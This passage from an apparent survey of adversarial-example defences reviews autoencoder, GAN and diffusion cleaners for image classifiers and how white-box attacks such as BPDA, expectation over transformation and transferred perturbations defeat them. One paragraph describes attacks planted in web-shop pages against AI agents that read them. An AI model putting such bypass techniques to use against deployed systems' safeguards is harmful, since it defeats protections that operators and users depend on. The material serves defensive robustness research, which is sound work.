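| U-Net, classification loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 71.1% |

The last four rows use the same architecture and training images, so the loss alone accounts for a gain of more than 50 percentage points at ε = 16. The classification loss did best on familiar attacks but slightly worse than the other guided losses on clean images and unfamiliar attacks, which suggests a little overfitting. Liao and colleagues call the attacks on Inception-v3 "white-box", but acknowledge in a footnote that they are oblivious. The attacks are also short, with at most four steps.

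A denoiser guided by one classifier can protect another. Liao and colleagues put a denoiser trained with Inception-v3 in front of a ResNet, and the ResNet's accuracy on images attacked at ε = 16 rose from 38.4% to 71.7%. A denoiser trained with the ResNet raised it to 72.9%. Another denoiser, trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes, raised accuracy on the remaining 250 from 15.3% to 65.7%. A system built on the feature loss won the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, ahead of 106 other teams.

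The guided denoiser works even though its output is further from the clean original, in pixels, than the attacked image it received. Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation that each denoiser removed against the one the attacker had added. The pixel-trained denoiser removed less than the attacker had added. The guided denoiser, which was trained on logits, removed more. It also added changes of its own, much as an attack network does, but these made the image easier to classify.

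Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, argue that a cleaner trained only on attacked images also subtracts the attack's perturbation from clean ones. A clean image x and its attacked version x + δ are nearly identical, so the cleaner should change both by about −δ, turning the clean image into x − δ. To estimate the effect on accuracy, they subtracted PGD perturbations from CIFAR-10 training images and gave the results to an undefended classifier. Its accuracy was 89.94%, compared with 95.16% when cleaning works perfectly. The argument assumes that a cleaner responds in nearly the same way to nearly identical images, which neural networks fail to do under attack. But it gives a plausible reason why training on attacked images alone needn't ruin clean ones.

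### Transformer cleaners

Chen and Lu built a cleaner from a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns to fill in missing patches of an image. They added a loss that penalizes pixel differences between the cleaned image and the clean one. On ImageNet, the cleaner's output typically differed from the original by about five brightness steps per pixel, so it blurs very little. They tested it only against attackers who didn't account for the cleaner, which they consider the practical case.

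Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, gave a denoising transformer both the image and its wavelet components, which separate coarse shapes from fine detail, because they had noticed that attacks damage fine detail most. They trained the denoiser with a pixel loss, then froze it and retrained the classifier on denoised images. On CIFAR-10, retraining raised accuracy under PGD from 74.81% to 83.29%. Cleaned images evidently differ from natural ones in ways that a classifier can learn to handle.

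That 83.29% is hard to believe as a measure of robustness. The perturbation limit was 0.05, or almost 13/255, and the best adversarially trained classifiers keep only about 75% accuracy at the smaller limit of 8/255. Pramanick and colleagues report no attack through the denoiser, so their attacker was probably unaware of it.

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) also starts from a masked autoencoder but allows for a better-informed attacker. Training first computes adversarial examples against the whole defended system, then adjusts the cleaner's weights to reduce the classifier's loss on them. This is close to adversarial training with the classifier frozen, except that the examples are computed using the cleaner's weights from before the adjustment.

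### Text, objects and radio signals

*TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) cleans images of text before a recognition system reads them. Its first autoencoder has an extra loss that compares distances between the images in a batch with distances between their codes. Images that form a cluster should therefore still form one after encoding. The loss preserves how the images are arranged relative to one another, not the shapes of individual letters, although the paper motivates it with the strokes and loops of letters. A VAE then adjusts the output. It is trained with a pixel loss and a classification loss, like the defence learning network, but only on clean images.

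Under a strong Carlini-Wagner attack, the system raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false identifications, from 4.30% to 75.15% on MNIST and from 33.85% to 68.82% on a set of handwritten letters. The PGD test on MNIST provides little evidence about the defence because the undefended classifier still scored 96.62%. Kumar and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker knew of the defence and tried to get around it.

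The results are much weaker for object detection. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer autoencoder on clean photographs of vehicles and placed it in front of the detector YOLOv5. Their attack added Perlin noise, a smooth computer-generated texture, and used no gradients. It lowered the detector's mean average precision, which measures how well it finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them, from 0.289 to 0.164. Cleaning the images raised it to 0.170, recovering about a twentieth of the loss.

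The score for roughly placed boxes rose from 0.278 to 0.308, while the score for precisely placed ones fell from 0.168 to 0.160. Song and colleagues attribute the fall to lost detail, since a detector needs sharp edges to place a box precisely. They don't report how the detector performs on unattacked photographs passed through the autoencoder, so the autoencoder may account for much of the remaining loss. The attacker knew nothing about the defence, which Song and colleagues list as a limitation.

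Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, apply the surface argument to radio. Their classifier identifies which of 24 modulation types a signal uses, that is, how the transmitter encodes information in the wave. They assume that clean signals lie near a thin surface, as images do. The denoiser is a transformer trained on mixtures of clean signal and random noise, tx + (1 − t)n, where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all signal). Although the method comes from diffusion models, the loss simplifies to

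‖x̂ − x‖² / (1 − t)²

which is the ordinary loss of a denoising autoencoder with extra weight on nearly clean signals. Cleaning takes a single pass.

The user sets the strength of the cleaning by choosing t, which specifies how noisy the network should assume the input is. At t = 0.90, the classifier correctly classified 80.39% of clean signals and 37.89% of those attacked by PGD at the lowest strength tested. At t = 0.80, these figures were 53.50% and 44.97%. Liu and colleagues chose t = 0.85, which gave 70.00% and 42.30%.

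They report that this beats adversarial training by at least a fifth under PGD, in a twelfth of the training time. But they define the attack on the classifier alone and report no attacks computed through the denoiser, so the attacker seems not to have known of it. Accuracy at the same strength and t = 0.85 was higher under AutoAttack (46.73%) than under PGD, which supports this reading because AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD and should do more damage to whatever system it targets. Perturbations fitted closely to the bare classifier probably survive the denoiser less well. The adversarially trained classifier had a harder test if it faced attacks computed on its own weights, as is usual.

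## Does the cleaning survive an attacker who knows about it?

A cleaning autoencoder g followed by a classifier f computes f(g(x)), which is just a longer neural network. An attacker who has the weights of both can attack it like any other network. Backpropagation simply continues through the cleaner to the original pixels:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x)

The Jacobian J(x) lists how much each pixel of the cleaner's output changes when each input pixel changes. Patterns that the cleaner removes completely contribute nothing to the gradient computed with J(x), so an attacker who follows that gradient moves towards patterns that get through.

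In the two-pixel example from the previous section, natural images have two equal pixels, and a perfect cleaner replaces both pixels with their average. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" whenever 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.45 is positive. The image (0.50, 0.50) scores 0.05, so the classifier answers "cat". An oblivious FGSM step with ε = 0.06 produces (0.44, 0.56), which scores −0.25, but the cleaner restores it to (0.50, 0.50) and the attack fails. A white-box attacker takes the averaging into account and darkens both pixels instead. The result, (0.44, 0.44), already has equal pixels, so the cleaner does not change it. It scores −0.01, and the attack succeeds.

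The cleaner makes this attack harder, because the same ε moves the score by 0.06 instead of 0.30. Real cleaners usually give less protection, because a photograph can change in many natural-looking ways and a learned cleaner has weaknesses of its own.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their defence learning network by attacking the cleaner and classifier together. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 88.5% to 13.75% with the cleaner trained on FGSM, and from 95.42% to 0.14% with the one trained on Carlini-Wagner. The undefended classifier's accuracy under FGSM was only 0.72%, so the first cleaner still helped a little, but FGSM takes a single step, and a multi-step attack such as PGD would probably have removed most of the remaining accuracy.

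### MagNet

Meng and Chen assumed a grey-box attack on MagNet, in which the attacker has the classifier's weights and knows that MagNet is in use, but doesn't have the autoencoders' weights. They didn't claim that MagNet would survive a white-box attack. To keep the autoencoders' weights secret, the defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random.

Carlini and Wagner got around this in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* by training 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16. They then searched for one perturbation that worked on all of them, minimising

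‖δ‖₂² + c · Σⱼ (classifier loss behind reformer j) + d · Σⱼ (excess over the threshold of detector j)

They reused the classifier loss from their earlier attack but required the target class to lead by 1 logit, so that the resulting image is more likely to transfer. They also made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so an image that passes them will usually pass the defender's too.

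The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, with a randomly chosen target class for each image. MagNet did force the attacker to change the images more, raising the average L2 size of the perturbation from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner didn't tune the attack's settings, and expected tuning to make the perturbations smaller. They tested their own CIFAR-10 version of the defence because Meng and Chen's published code didn't include one.

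The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, run on the cleaner and classifier together, also succeeded on every image against APE-GAN, a similar cleaner trained with a discriminator. The attacked images were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and cleaning increased that to 5.8, so the attack had caused the cleaner to add to the distortion. Faint lines in the attacked digits became more visible after cleaning.

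### The guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues tested their guided denoiser only under oblivious attack. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested it with white-box attacks, using the released code and weights. The denoiser is differentiable and contains no randomness, so they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. With perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%, and every attempt to make the classifier output a chosen class succeeded. Accuracy under oblivious attack at the same limit had been 74% to 76%.

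The denoiser was trained only on images attacked in advance, without a denoiser in place, so its training included no perturbations designed to get past it. Such a denoiser can even lower accuracy under attack. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, built guided denoisers for smaller datasets and attacked them with full knowledge of the defense. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy under FGSM was 18.1% with the denoiser and 22.6% without it.

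*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) calls this the robustness degradation effect. It attributes the effect partly to the fixed training examples, but finds that replacing them doesn't completely remove it. The other cause it gives is that the training doesn't account for how vulnerable the cleaner and classifier are as a combined model, so it proposes training the cleaner to reduce that vulnerability as well.

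Researchers disagree about how much an oblivious test is worth. Chen and Lu consider it the practical case, but Athalye and Carlini argue that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence. Carlini and Wagner defined the oblivious attacker as extremely weak to show that some defences fail even then, and never meant passing this test to be evidence of security. Their attack on MagNet supports Athalye and Carlini's view, because they needed to know only what kind of cleaner the defender used. A cleaner may still stop people who reuse old adversarial examples, but defenders can't rely on it once someone guesses that it is there.

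### Cleaners without a useful gradient

Some cleaning steps are not differentiable. Suppose a cleaner rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and a slightly brighter one would too, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. JPEG compression uses similar rounding.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way around this called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the forward pass, the image goes through the real cleaner. In the backward pass, the attacker replaces the cleaner with a differentiable function that behaves similarly. A cleaner should return roughly the image it receives, so the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is often close enough:

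∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), with z = g(x)

For the rounded pixel, which starts at 0.52, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5 and finds, say, that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The first few steps of 0.01 don't change the rounded value. After the fourth step, the pixel reaches 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The classifier's input has now changed by 0.1, although the attacker changed the pixel by only 0.04.

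BPDA's gradients are inexact, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. It also needs the real cleaner in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective or failed altogether.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. One broken defence used image transformations, including JPEG compression. The best of these transformations had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet under earlier attacks, but the new attack reduced it to 0%. One of the paper's techniques, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), substitutes an approximate gradient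 where a defence has none. It also applies when a gradient exists but is too unstable to use, as in Defense-GAN, which runs a long optimisation for every image it cleans.

### Cleaners that use randomness

A defence can also make random choices for every image, such as how far to shift it or how much noise to add. The gradient an attacker computes for one random draw may not apply to the next.

The standard solution, expectation over transformation (EOT), comes from work on physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted perturbations that would still fool a classifier when the camera angle or lighting changed. They optimised the average result over random transformations t, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

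∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

At each step, the attacker samples several transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. Researchers used this method to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle, which an ImageNet classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in 2.

Suppose the true gradient for some pixel is 1, and the defence's randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. One sample of the gradient has the right sign 63% of the time. The average of ten samples has the right sign 85% of the time, and the average of a hundred almost always does. The attack needs more computation, but the defence hasn't removed the adversarial examples.

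Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT on a defence that randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. Its designers had tested it with only one gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with perturbations of up to about 8/255. Another defence randomly resized and padded each photograph. Its designers had called a search over many more transformations "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, which EOT reduced to 0%.

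### Noise mistaken for robustness

Nguyen and colleagues paired their cleaner with a second defence that adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the classifier's logits. The noise raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.03% to 93.60% on MNIST and from 0% to 77.70% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under FGSM hardly changed, going from 0.72% to 0.74% on MNIST and from 4.21% to 4.19% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples were evidently still plentiful, and the noise had only disrupted one way of finding them.

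The disruption probably comes from Carlini-Wagner's test for success. The attack keeps the smallest change that has produced the wrong class. Suppose the correct class still leads another class by 3 logits. The noise reverses their order about 1.7% of the time, so this will happen repeatedly over thousands of steps, and the attack will record a success each time. When the classifier later receives the saved image with fresh noise, it almost always classifies it correctly.

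Nguyen and colleagues considered an attacker who averages the logits over many draws. Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner on MNIST was 95.14% with 500 draws and 82.07% with 5,000, and they concluded that averaging doesn't work well. But the attacker also needs to give the wrong class a margin, which Carlini-Wagner's confidence setting provides. Averaging 5,000 draws reduces the noise in the search to about 0.014, so without a margin the attack stops almost exactly on the decision boundary, where fresh noise restores the correct answer about half the time. (This still doesn't fully explain an accuracy of 82%.) If the wrong class's logit is 5 higher than the correct class's, fresh noise restores the correct answer only about once in 5,000 tries.

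A white-box attacker wouldn't need to average over the noise. Noise added to the logits doesn't change their gradients, so the attacker can remove it, attack the ordinary classifier and require the wrong class to win by a few logits. Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing this attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several signs that a defence is blocking gradients instead of resisting attacks:

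- One-step attacks do more damage than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't succeed on every image.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't make attacks more successful.

The noise defence roughly fits the first sign, since FGSM did far more damage than Carlini-Wagner. The comparison isn't exact, because FGSM may have changed the images more.

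### Attacking the cleaner in repeated rounds

If a cleaner fails because it never trained on attacks against itself, the obvious fix is to train it on them. Nguyen and colleagues did this for five rounds on MNIST, each time attacking the current system and training a new cleaner on the results, while keeping the classifier the same. The table shows each round's accuracy on new FGSM examples computed against that round's system.

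| Round | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under fresh FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cleaner) | 99.36% | 0.72% |
| 1 | 97.70% | 13.70% |
| 2 | 97.61% | 24.86% |
| 3 | 97.95% | 43.39% |
| 4 | 97.79% | 52.88% |
| 5 | 97.77% | 56.57% |

Each round adds to the training data instead of replacing it, so that the cleaner still works against earlier attacks. Nguyen and colleagues also add another copy of the clean images each time, because otherwise the attacked images far outnumber them and accuracy on clean images drops. By the fifth round, the cleaner trains on ten times the original amount of data. They stopped when a round took more than 24 hours, and CIFAR-10 required too much computation within two rounds.

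The method barely helped against Carlini-Wagner. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the attack's tiny perturbations reveal only a small fraction of the inputs that the system gets wrong, so fixing them all would take a huge number of rounds. The gains against FGSM were also shrinking, from 18.5 points in round three to 3.7 in round five. The 56.57% accuracy was measured against the same kind of one-step attack that produced the training examples. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε had no resistance to PGD, and nothing suggests that this cleaner would be different.

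### AdvAE

Adversarial training avoids the growing dataset by computing new attacks for every batch and then discarding them. Li, Tian and colleagues applied it to a cleaner. Their method, AdvAE, freezes a classifier f that has already trained on clean images and adjusts only the weights φ of an autoencoder A:

minimise over φ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(A_φ(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(A_φ(x), x) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum by attacking the autoencoder and classifier together, using the current weights. The second term penalises changes to clean images, where D measures how far the autoencoder's output is from its input. On MNIST, the autoencoder preserved clean accuracy without this term, so λ was 0. On CIFAR-10, λ was 1 and the autoencoder was a U-Net.

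*Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* limits perturbations to the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and to 0.3 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, both training and testing use ten PGD steps of 2/255. The table gives accuracy under white-box attack.

| Dataset and defence | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 99.6% | 41.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
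| MNIST, guided denoiser | 98.3% | 57.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, AdvAE | 99.1% | 96.9% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 99.5% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 89.2% | 22.6% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, guided denoiser | 83.3% | 18.1% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, AdvAE | 63.5% | 50.8% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 71.1% | 52.1% | 48.2% | 0.0% |

Under PGD, AdvAE protects the classifier almost as well as adversarially training it, while the guided denoiser gives no protection. The results come from 1,000 test images and a single training run, so the 4.6-point gap on CIFAR-10 is only a little larger than chance could produce.

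AdvAE doesn't show the usual signs of blocked gradients under PGD. The iterated attack does more damage than FGSM, and the white-box attack does more damage than weaker ones. On CIFAR-10, AdvAE kept 62.8% accuracy under oblivious PGD and 60.9% under a black-box attack that used a substitute network trained on the system's responses to queries.

The Carlini-Wagner column is harder to interpret. Li, Tian and colleagues take the 0.2% on CIFAR-10 to mean that AdvAE gives no protection against L2 attacks. But they mention no limit on the size of these perturbations, and without one an attack should eventually fool any classifier on every image. The 0.2% is informative only if we know how large the changes were. By the same reasoning, the 82.7% and 93.0% on MNIST probably mean that the search, which ran for at most 1,000 steps, failed to find a working perturbation for many digits.

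AdvAE improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.2% to 63.5%. Part of this loss may come from the setup, because adversarial training in the same experiment reached only 71.1% on clean images, whereas Mądry and colleagues reached about 87% with a larger network.

### One cleaner for several classifiers

Adversarial training hardens one classifier at a time. A hardened cleaner would be more useful if people could place it in front of other classifiers, because they would not have to harden each one.

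*Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues, 2019) trained one cleaner for three classifiers. Its method, AAA, keeps the classifiers frozen and periodically switches to another of the three at random during training. The table compares AAA on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training of each classifier separately. The attack used 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, restarted ten times, and targeted the cleaner and classifier together.

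| Classifier | Clean, adversarially trained | Clean, behind AAA | PGD, adversarially trained | PGD, behind AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.49% | 80.06% | 45.89% | 45.34% |
| VGG-19 | 71.95% | 78.22% | 39.73% | 42.94% |
| Small convolutional network | 69.48% | 79.60% | 36.40% | 45.16% |

The cleaner matched adversarial training for the strongest classifier and beat it for the other two. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks have trouble learning to resist attacks, and here the U-Net makes the whole system larger. The three defended systems score similarly even though their classifiers differ a lot, which suggests that most of the robustness comes from the U-Net.

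It is harder to protect a classifier that was not used to train the autoencoder. Li, Tian and colleagues trained AdvAE with one MNIST classifier, then attacked AdvAE paired with each of four others. Accuracy under PGD was 94.8% with the original classifier and between 88.2% and 90.9% with three other convolutional networks. With a fully connected network, it was 71.8%, and clean accuracy fell to 79.7%. Training AdvAE with three convolutional classifiers raised the fully connected network's accuracy to 85.4% under PGD and its clean accuracy to 95.0%.

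Vaishnavi and colleagues had much less success at first. They trained a cleaner with two MNIST classifiers, using only the classification loss, then tested it with a different classifier, a fully connected network. Accuracy was 28.75% on clean digits and 11.85% under PGD. People couldn't recognise the cleaned digits, so the cleaner had apparently learned to produce patterns that only the two training classifiers could recognise. AdvAE also used no reconstruction loss on MNIST, yet it transferred far better. A stronger attack can't explain the gap, because accuracy on clean digits differed too. The gap may come from the architectures or from luck in training.

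Adding a pixel loss between the cleaned image and the clean original largely solved the problem on MNIST. The next table gives results for unseen fully connected classifiers. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and its limit was 0.2.

| Training loss | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 28.75% | 11.85% | 33.60% | 22.54% |
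| Pixels only | 98.21% | 82.17% | 88.38% | 28.71% |
| Both | 98.12% | 85.33% | 74.44% | 49.67% |

On Fashion-MNIST, reusing the cleaner was a poor substitute for adversarially training the unseen classifier itself, which gave 61.28% accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, the robustness didn't transfer to unseen classifiers. Li, Tian and colleagues left that experiment for future work. The guided denoiser did protect unseen classifiers on large photographs, but only against attackers who didn't know about it. White-box robustness has so far carried over to new classifiers only on very simple images.

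### A cleaner that has to stay secret

In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (AAAI 2025), Li, Yin and colleagues trained a tiny autoencoder on clean images, froze it, and then adversarially trained the classifier that takes its output. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder has three layers with three filters each. The PGD examples used in the adversarial training went through both networks.

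With this autoencoder, a ResNet-18 scored 82.20% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 48.45% for ordinary adversarial training. The 82.20% isn't white-box robust accuracy. Li, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder must stay undetected, because attacking it together with the classifier would greatly weaken the defence. The score therefore isn't directly comparable with the best robust accuracy on record, about 75%, which came from a much larger network.

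Other results in the paper confirm this. The one-step FGSM attack lowered accuracy to 79.21%, further than PGD did, at 82.19%. Perturbations computed with AutoAttack on a different network, a ResNet-34, lowered accuracy to 63.96%, well below the 82.20% from the supposedly stronger attack. Adding the autoencoder to a classifier that had never trained on adversarial examples also raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 1.86% to 77.74%. That would make an ordinary classifier more robust than the best adversarially trained networks, which nine small filters can't plausibly do.

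The transferred perturbations better show what the autoencoder adds. After 110 epochs (passes through the training data), it raised accuracy under the ResNet-34's perturbations from 61.94% to 63.96%, but lowered accuracy under a VGG-16's from 67.36% to 66.61%. After 200 epochs, it raised accuracy by 5.2 and 3.4 points, respectively. These changes are modest and inconsistent compared with the headline gain of almost 34 points.

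Li, Yin and colleagues suggest hiding the real autoencoder among many decoy autoencoders and keeping spares in case an attacker discovers it. They assume that a perturbation made for one autoencoder will rarely work on another. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet is strong evidence against this, since perturbations computed on 32 autoencoders fooled others that weren't used to compute them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds similar transfer between newer cleaners, with perturbations computed through one diffusion-based cleaner at a limit of 4/255 also working on several others.

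### Later tests

AdvAE and AAA both date from 2019, before AutoAttack appeared in 2020, so neither paper includes it. No independent attack on either defence seems to have appeared since. Vaishnavi and colleagues tried two attacks of their own that targeted the autoencoder, but neither broke the defence. One added the reconstruction error to PGD's loss, and the other pushed the autoencoder's code towards that of an image from another class.

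AutoAttack might not lower these scores by much. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which was trained in nearly the same way as AdvAE and AAA, scored less than two points lower under AutoAttack than under 20 steps of PGD. AAA's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 might therefore be a few points below 45%. This is only a guess, because a deep U-Net in front of the classifier could make gradients less reliable in ways that PGD wouldn't reveal.

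*AMRM-Pure* tests its cleaner, which is built from a masked autoencoder, against AutoAttack with gradients through the whole system. But the paper cites several studies that found AutoAttack too weak a test of diffusion-based cleaners, because the cleaners' gradients are unreliable, and one that found PGD with EOT more effective. It uses AutoAttack anyway, to allow comparison with adversarial training.

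An AutoAttack score also means little unless the attack includes the cleaner. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) runs AutoAttack on a bare ResNet-50, then cleans the resulting images and reports that accuracy largely recovers. This attack is oblivious to the cleaner, as in the test the guided denoiser passed in 2017. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses a better test. It attacks its deterministic cleaner with BPDA and gives the attacker the seed of the random number generator, so the defence can't benefit from hidden randomness.

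Even an attack that takes the defence into account can be too narrow a test. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises earlier work for testing an improved defence only with the attack that had broken the previous version. A new defence needs a new attack designed for it. The repeated rounds of FGSM have this problem. AdvAE and AAA have it to a lesser degree, since they were trained on PGD and tested mostly against it.

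The same failure has appeared in AI agents that read web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two defenses, JPEG compression and random noise, on web-shop pages, where the seller controls the content and could plant a perturbation. Both seemed to work while the attacker didn't know about them. The attacker then used BPDA to get through the compression and averaged over two draws of the noise at each step, which removed most of the protection.

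## Do GANs and diffusion models clean inputs better than autoencoders?

An autoencoder cleans an image in a single pass, and its output may not look natural. GANs and diffusion models learn to generate natural-looking images, so researchers hoped they would remove more of a perturbation. Against attackers who know about the cleaner, GANs have done no better than autoencoders. Diffusion models have done better, by about ten percentage points in the one comparison that keeps the rest of the method the same. But they are slow, and early tests greatly overstated how well they work.

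### Two ways to use a GAN

APE-GAN, which Carlini and Wagner broke along with MagNet, is still an encoder-decoder that cleans each image in one pass. Only its training is different. The generator G receives an attacked image x′ and minimises

a · ‖G(x′) − x‖² − b · log D(G(x′))

where x is the clean original and a and b are weights. Meanwhile the discriminator D learns to tell clean originals from G's outputs. The pixel term alone would encourage blur, which D can recognise and penalise. D plays no part after training, however, so an attacker faces an ordinary differentiable network that has never trained on attacks against itself.

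Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, did without an encoder. They trained a GAN on clean images only and cleaned each input x by searching for the closest image that the generator could produce:

1. Draw a random vector z and generate the image G(z).
2. Adjust z by gradient descent to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖², for 200 steps on MNIST.
3. Repeat from ten random starting points and keep the best z.
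4. Give G(z) to the classifier and discard x.

The classifier therefore receives only images that the generator can produce, whereas an autoencoder can pass on a distorted image. Cleaning a digit takes about 2,000 forward and backward passes through the generator, but only one forward pass through an autoencoder.

Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracy above 90% on MNIST, and usually close to 99%, under FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks aimed at the classifier. They expected the long search to make useful gradients hard to compute, but BPDA gets around this. In one re-test with BPDA, accuracy on MNIST was 44.0% under PGD and 36.5% under Carlini-Wagner. AdvAE, the autoencoder trained on attacks against itself, was 94.8% accurate on MNIST under PGD.

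Defense-GAN would be vulnerable even with a perfect search for the closest image its generator can produce. If an adversarial example x′ is an output of the generator, the closest image is x′, and cleaning changes nothing. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found such images by searching over z for outputs that were close to a real digit but that the classifier got wrong. In practice, Defense-GAN's imperfect search moved these images slightly, which often made the attack fail. Their BPDA attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only 45% of the time.

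Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, searched for pairs of vectors that generate nearly identical images but receive different labels. They report that this attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. The problem affects every cleaner that relies on a surface of natural images, because moving an input back to that surface helps only if the classifier is reliable there.

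### Cleaning with a diffusion model

The network inside a diffusion model is a denoising autoencoder with one extra input, the noise level σ. It learns to minimise

E ‖D(x + σn, σ) − x‖²

over clean images x, random noise n and many values of σ. When there is a lot of noise, many different images could lie behind it, and a single pass returns a blurred average of them. The model therefore removes the noise gradually. To go from noise level σ to a slightly lower level σ′, it computes

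x ← x − ((σ − σ′) / σ) · (x − D(x, σ))

A step from 0.20 to 0.15, for instance, moves the image a quarter of the way to the network's current estimate of the clean picture. The network then makes a new estimate from the result.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) turned this into a cleaner called DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure adds random noise to the input, runs the denoising steps until the noise is gone and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It needs no attacked images for training. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, timed it at 4.13 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on an H100, a fast data-centre GPU, using 100 steps. (They are a different group from the one that built the defence learning network.)

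### How much noise to add

The noise has to hide the perturbation without hiding what the picture shows. For a single image, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the noisy clean version and the noisy attacked version is

‖δ‖₂² / (2σ²)

When this divergence is near zero, no method can distinguish the noised clean image from the noised attacked one. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74. DiffPure's usual noise for this dataset has a standard deviation (σ) of about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a divergence of about 52. Raising σ to 2 would lower the divergence to 0.38.

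DiffPure's noise is much larger than the perturbation at any single pixel, about 43 brightness steps compared with 8. But the perturbation is a coordinated pattern across 3,072 numbers, and along the direction of that pattern it is ten times larger than the noise. The cleaner therefore has to distinguish the pattern from the picture's content, and an attacker with good gradients can search for patterns that it leaves in as content.

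More noise would hide the pattern but also erase the picture. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the type of diffusion model used in DiffPure on a photograph of a panda, the bamboo stick was lost at level 4 on their noise scale, and the panda was unrecognisable at 16. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise grows, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that the cleaned image still belongs to the right class.

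### What the first attacks got wrong

A white-box attack on DiffPure has to pass gradients back through about a hundred denoising steps, and storing every intermediate result can take more memory than a GPU has. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation backwards. Its gradients are approximate, and the errors weakened the attack.

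Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a version of the cleaner with fewer, longer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fit in memory. They averaged these gradients over many draws of the noise and tested the resulting images on the full cleaner. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10, always with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

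| Attack on DiffPure | Perturbation limit | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 8/255 | 81.4% |
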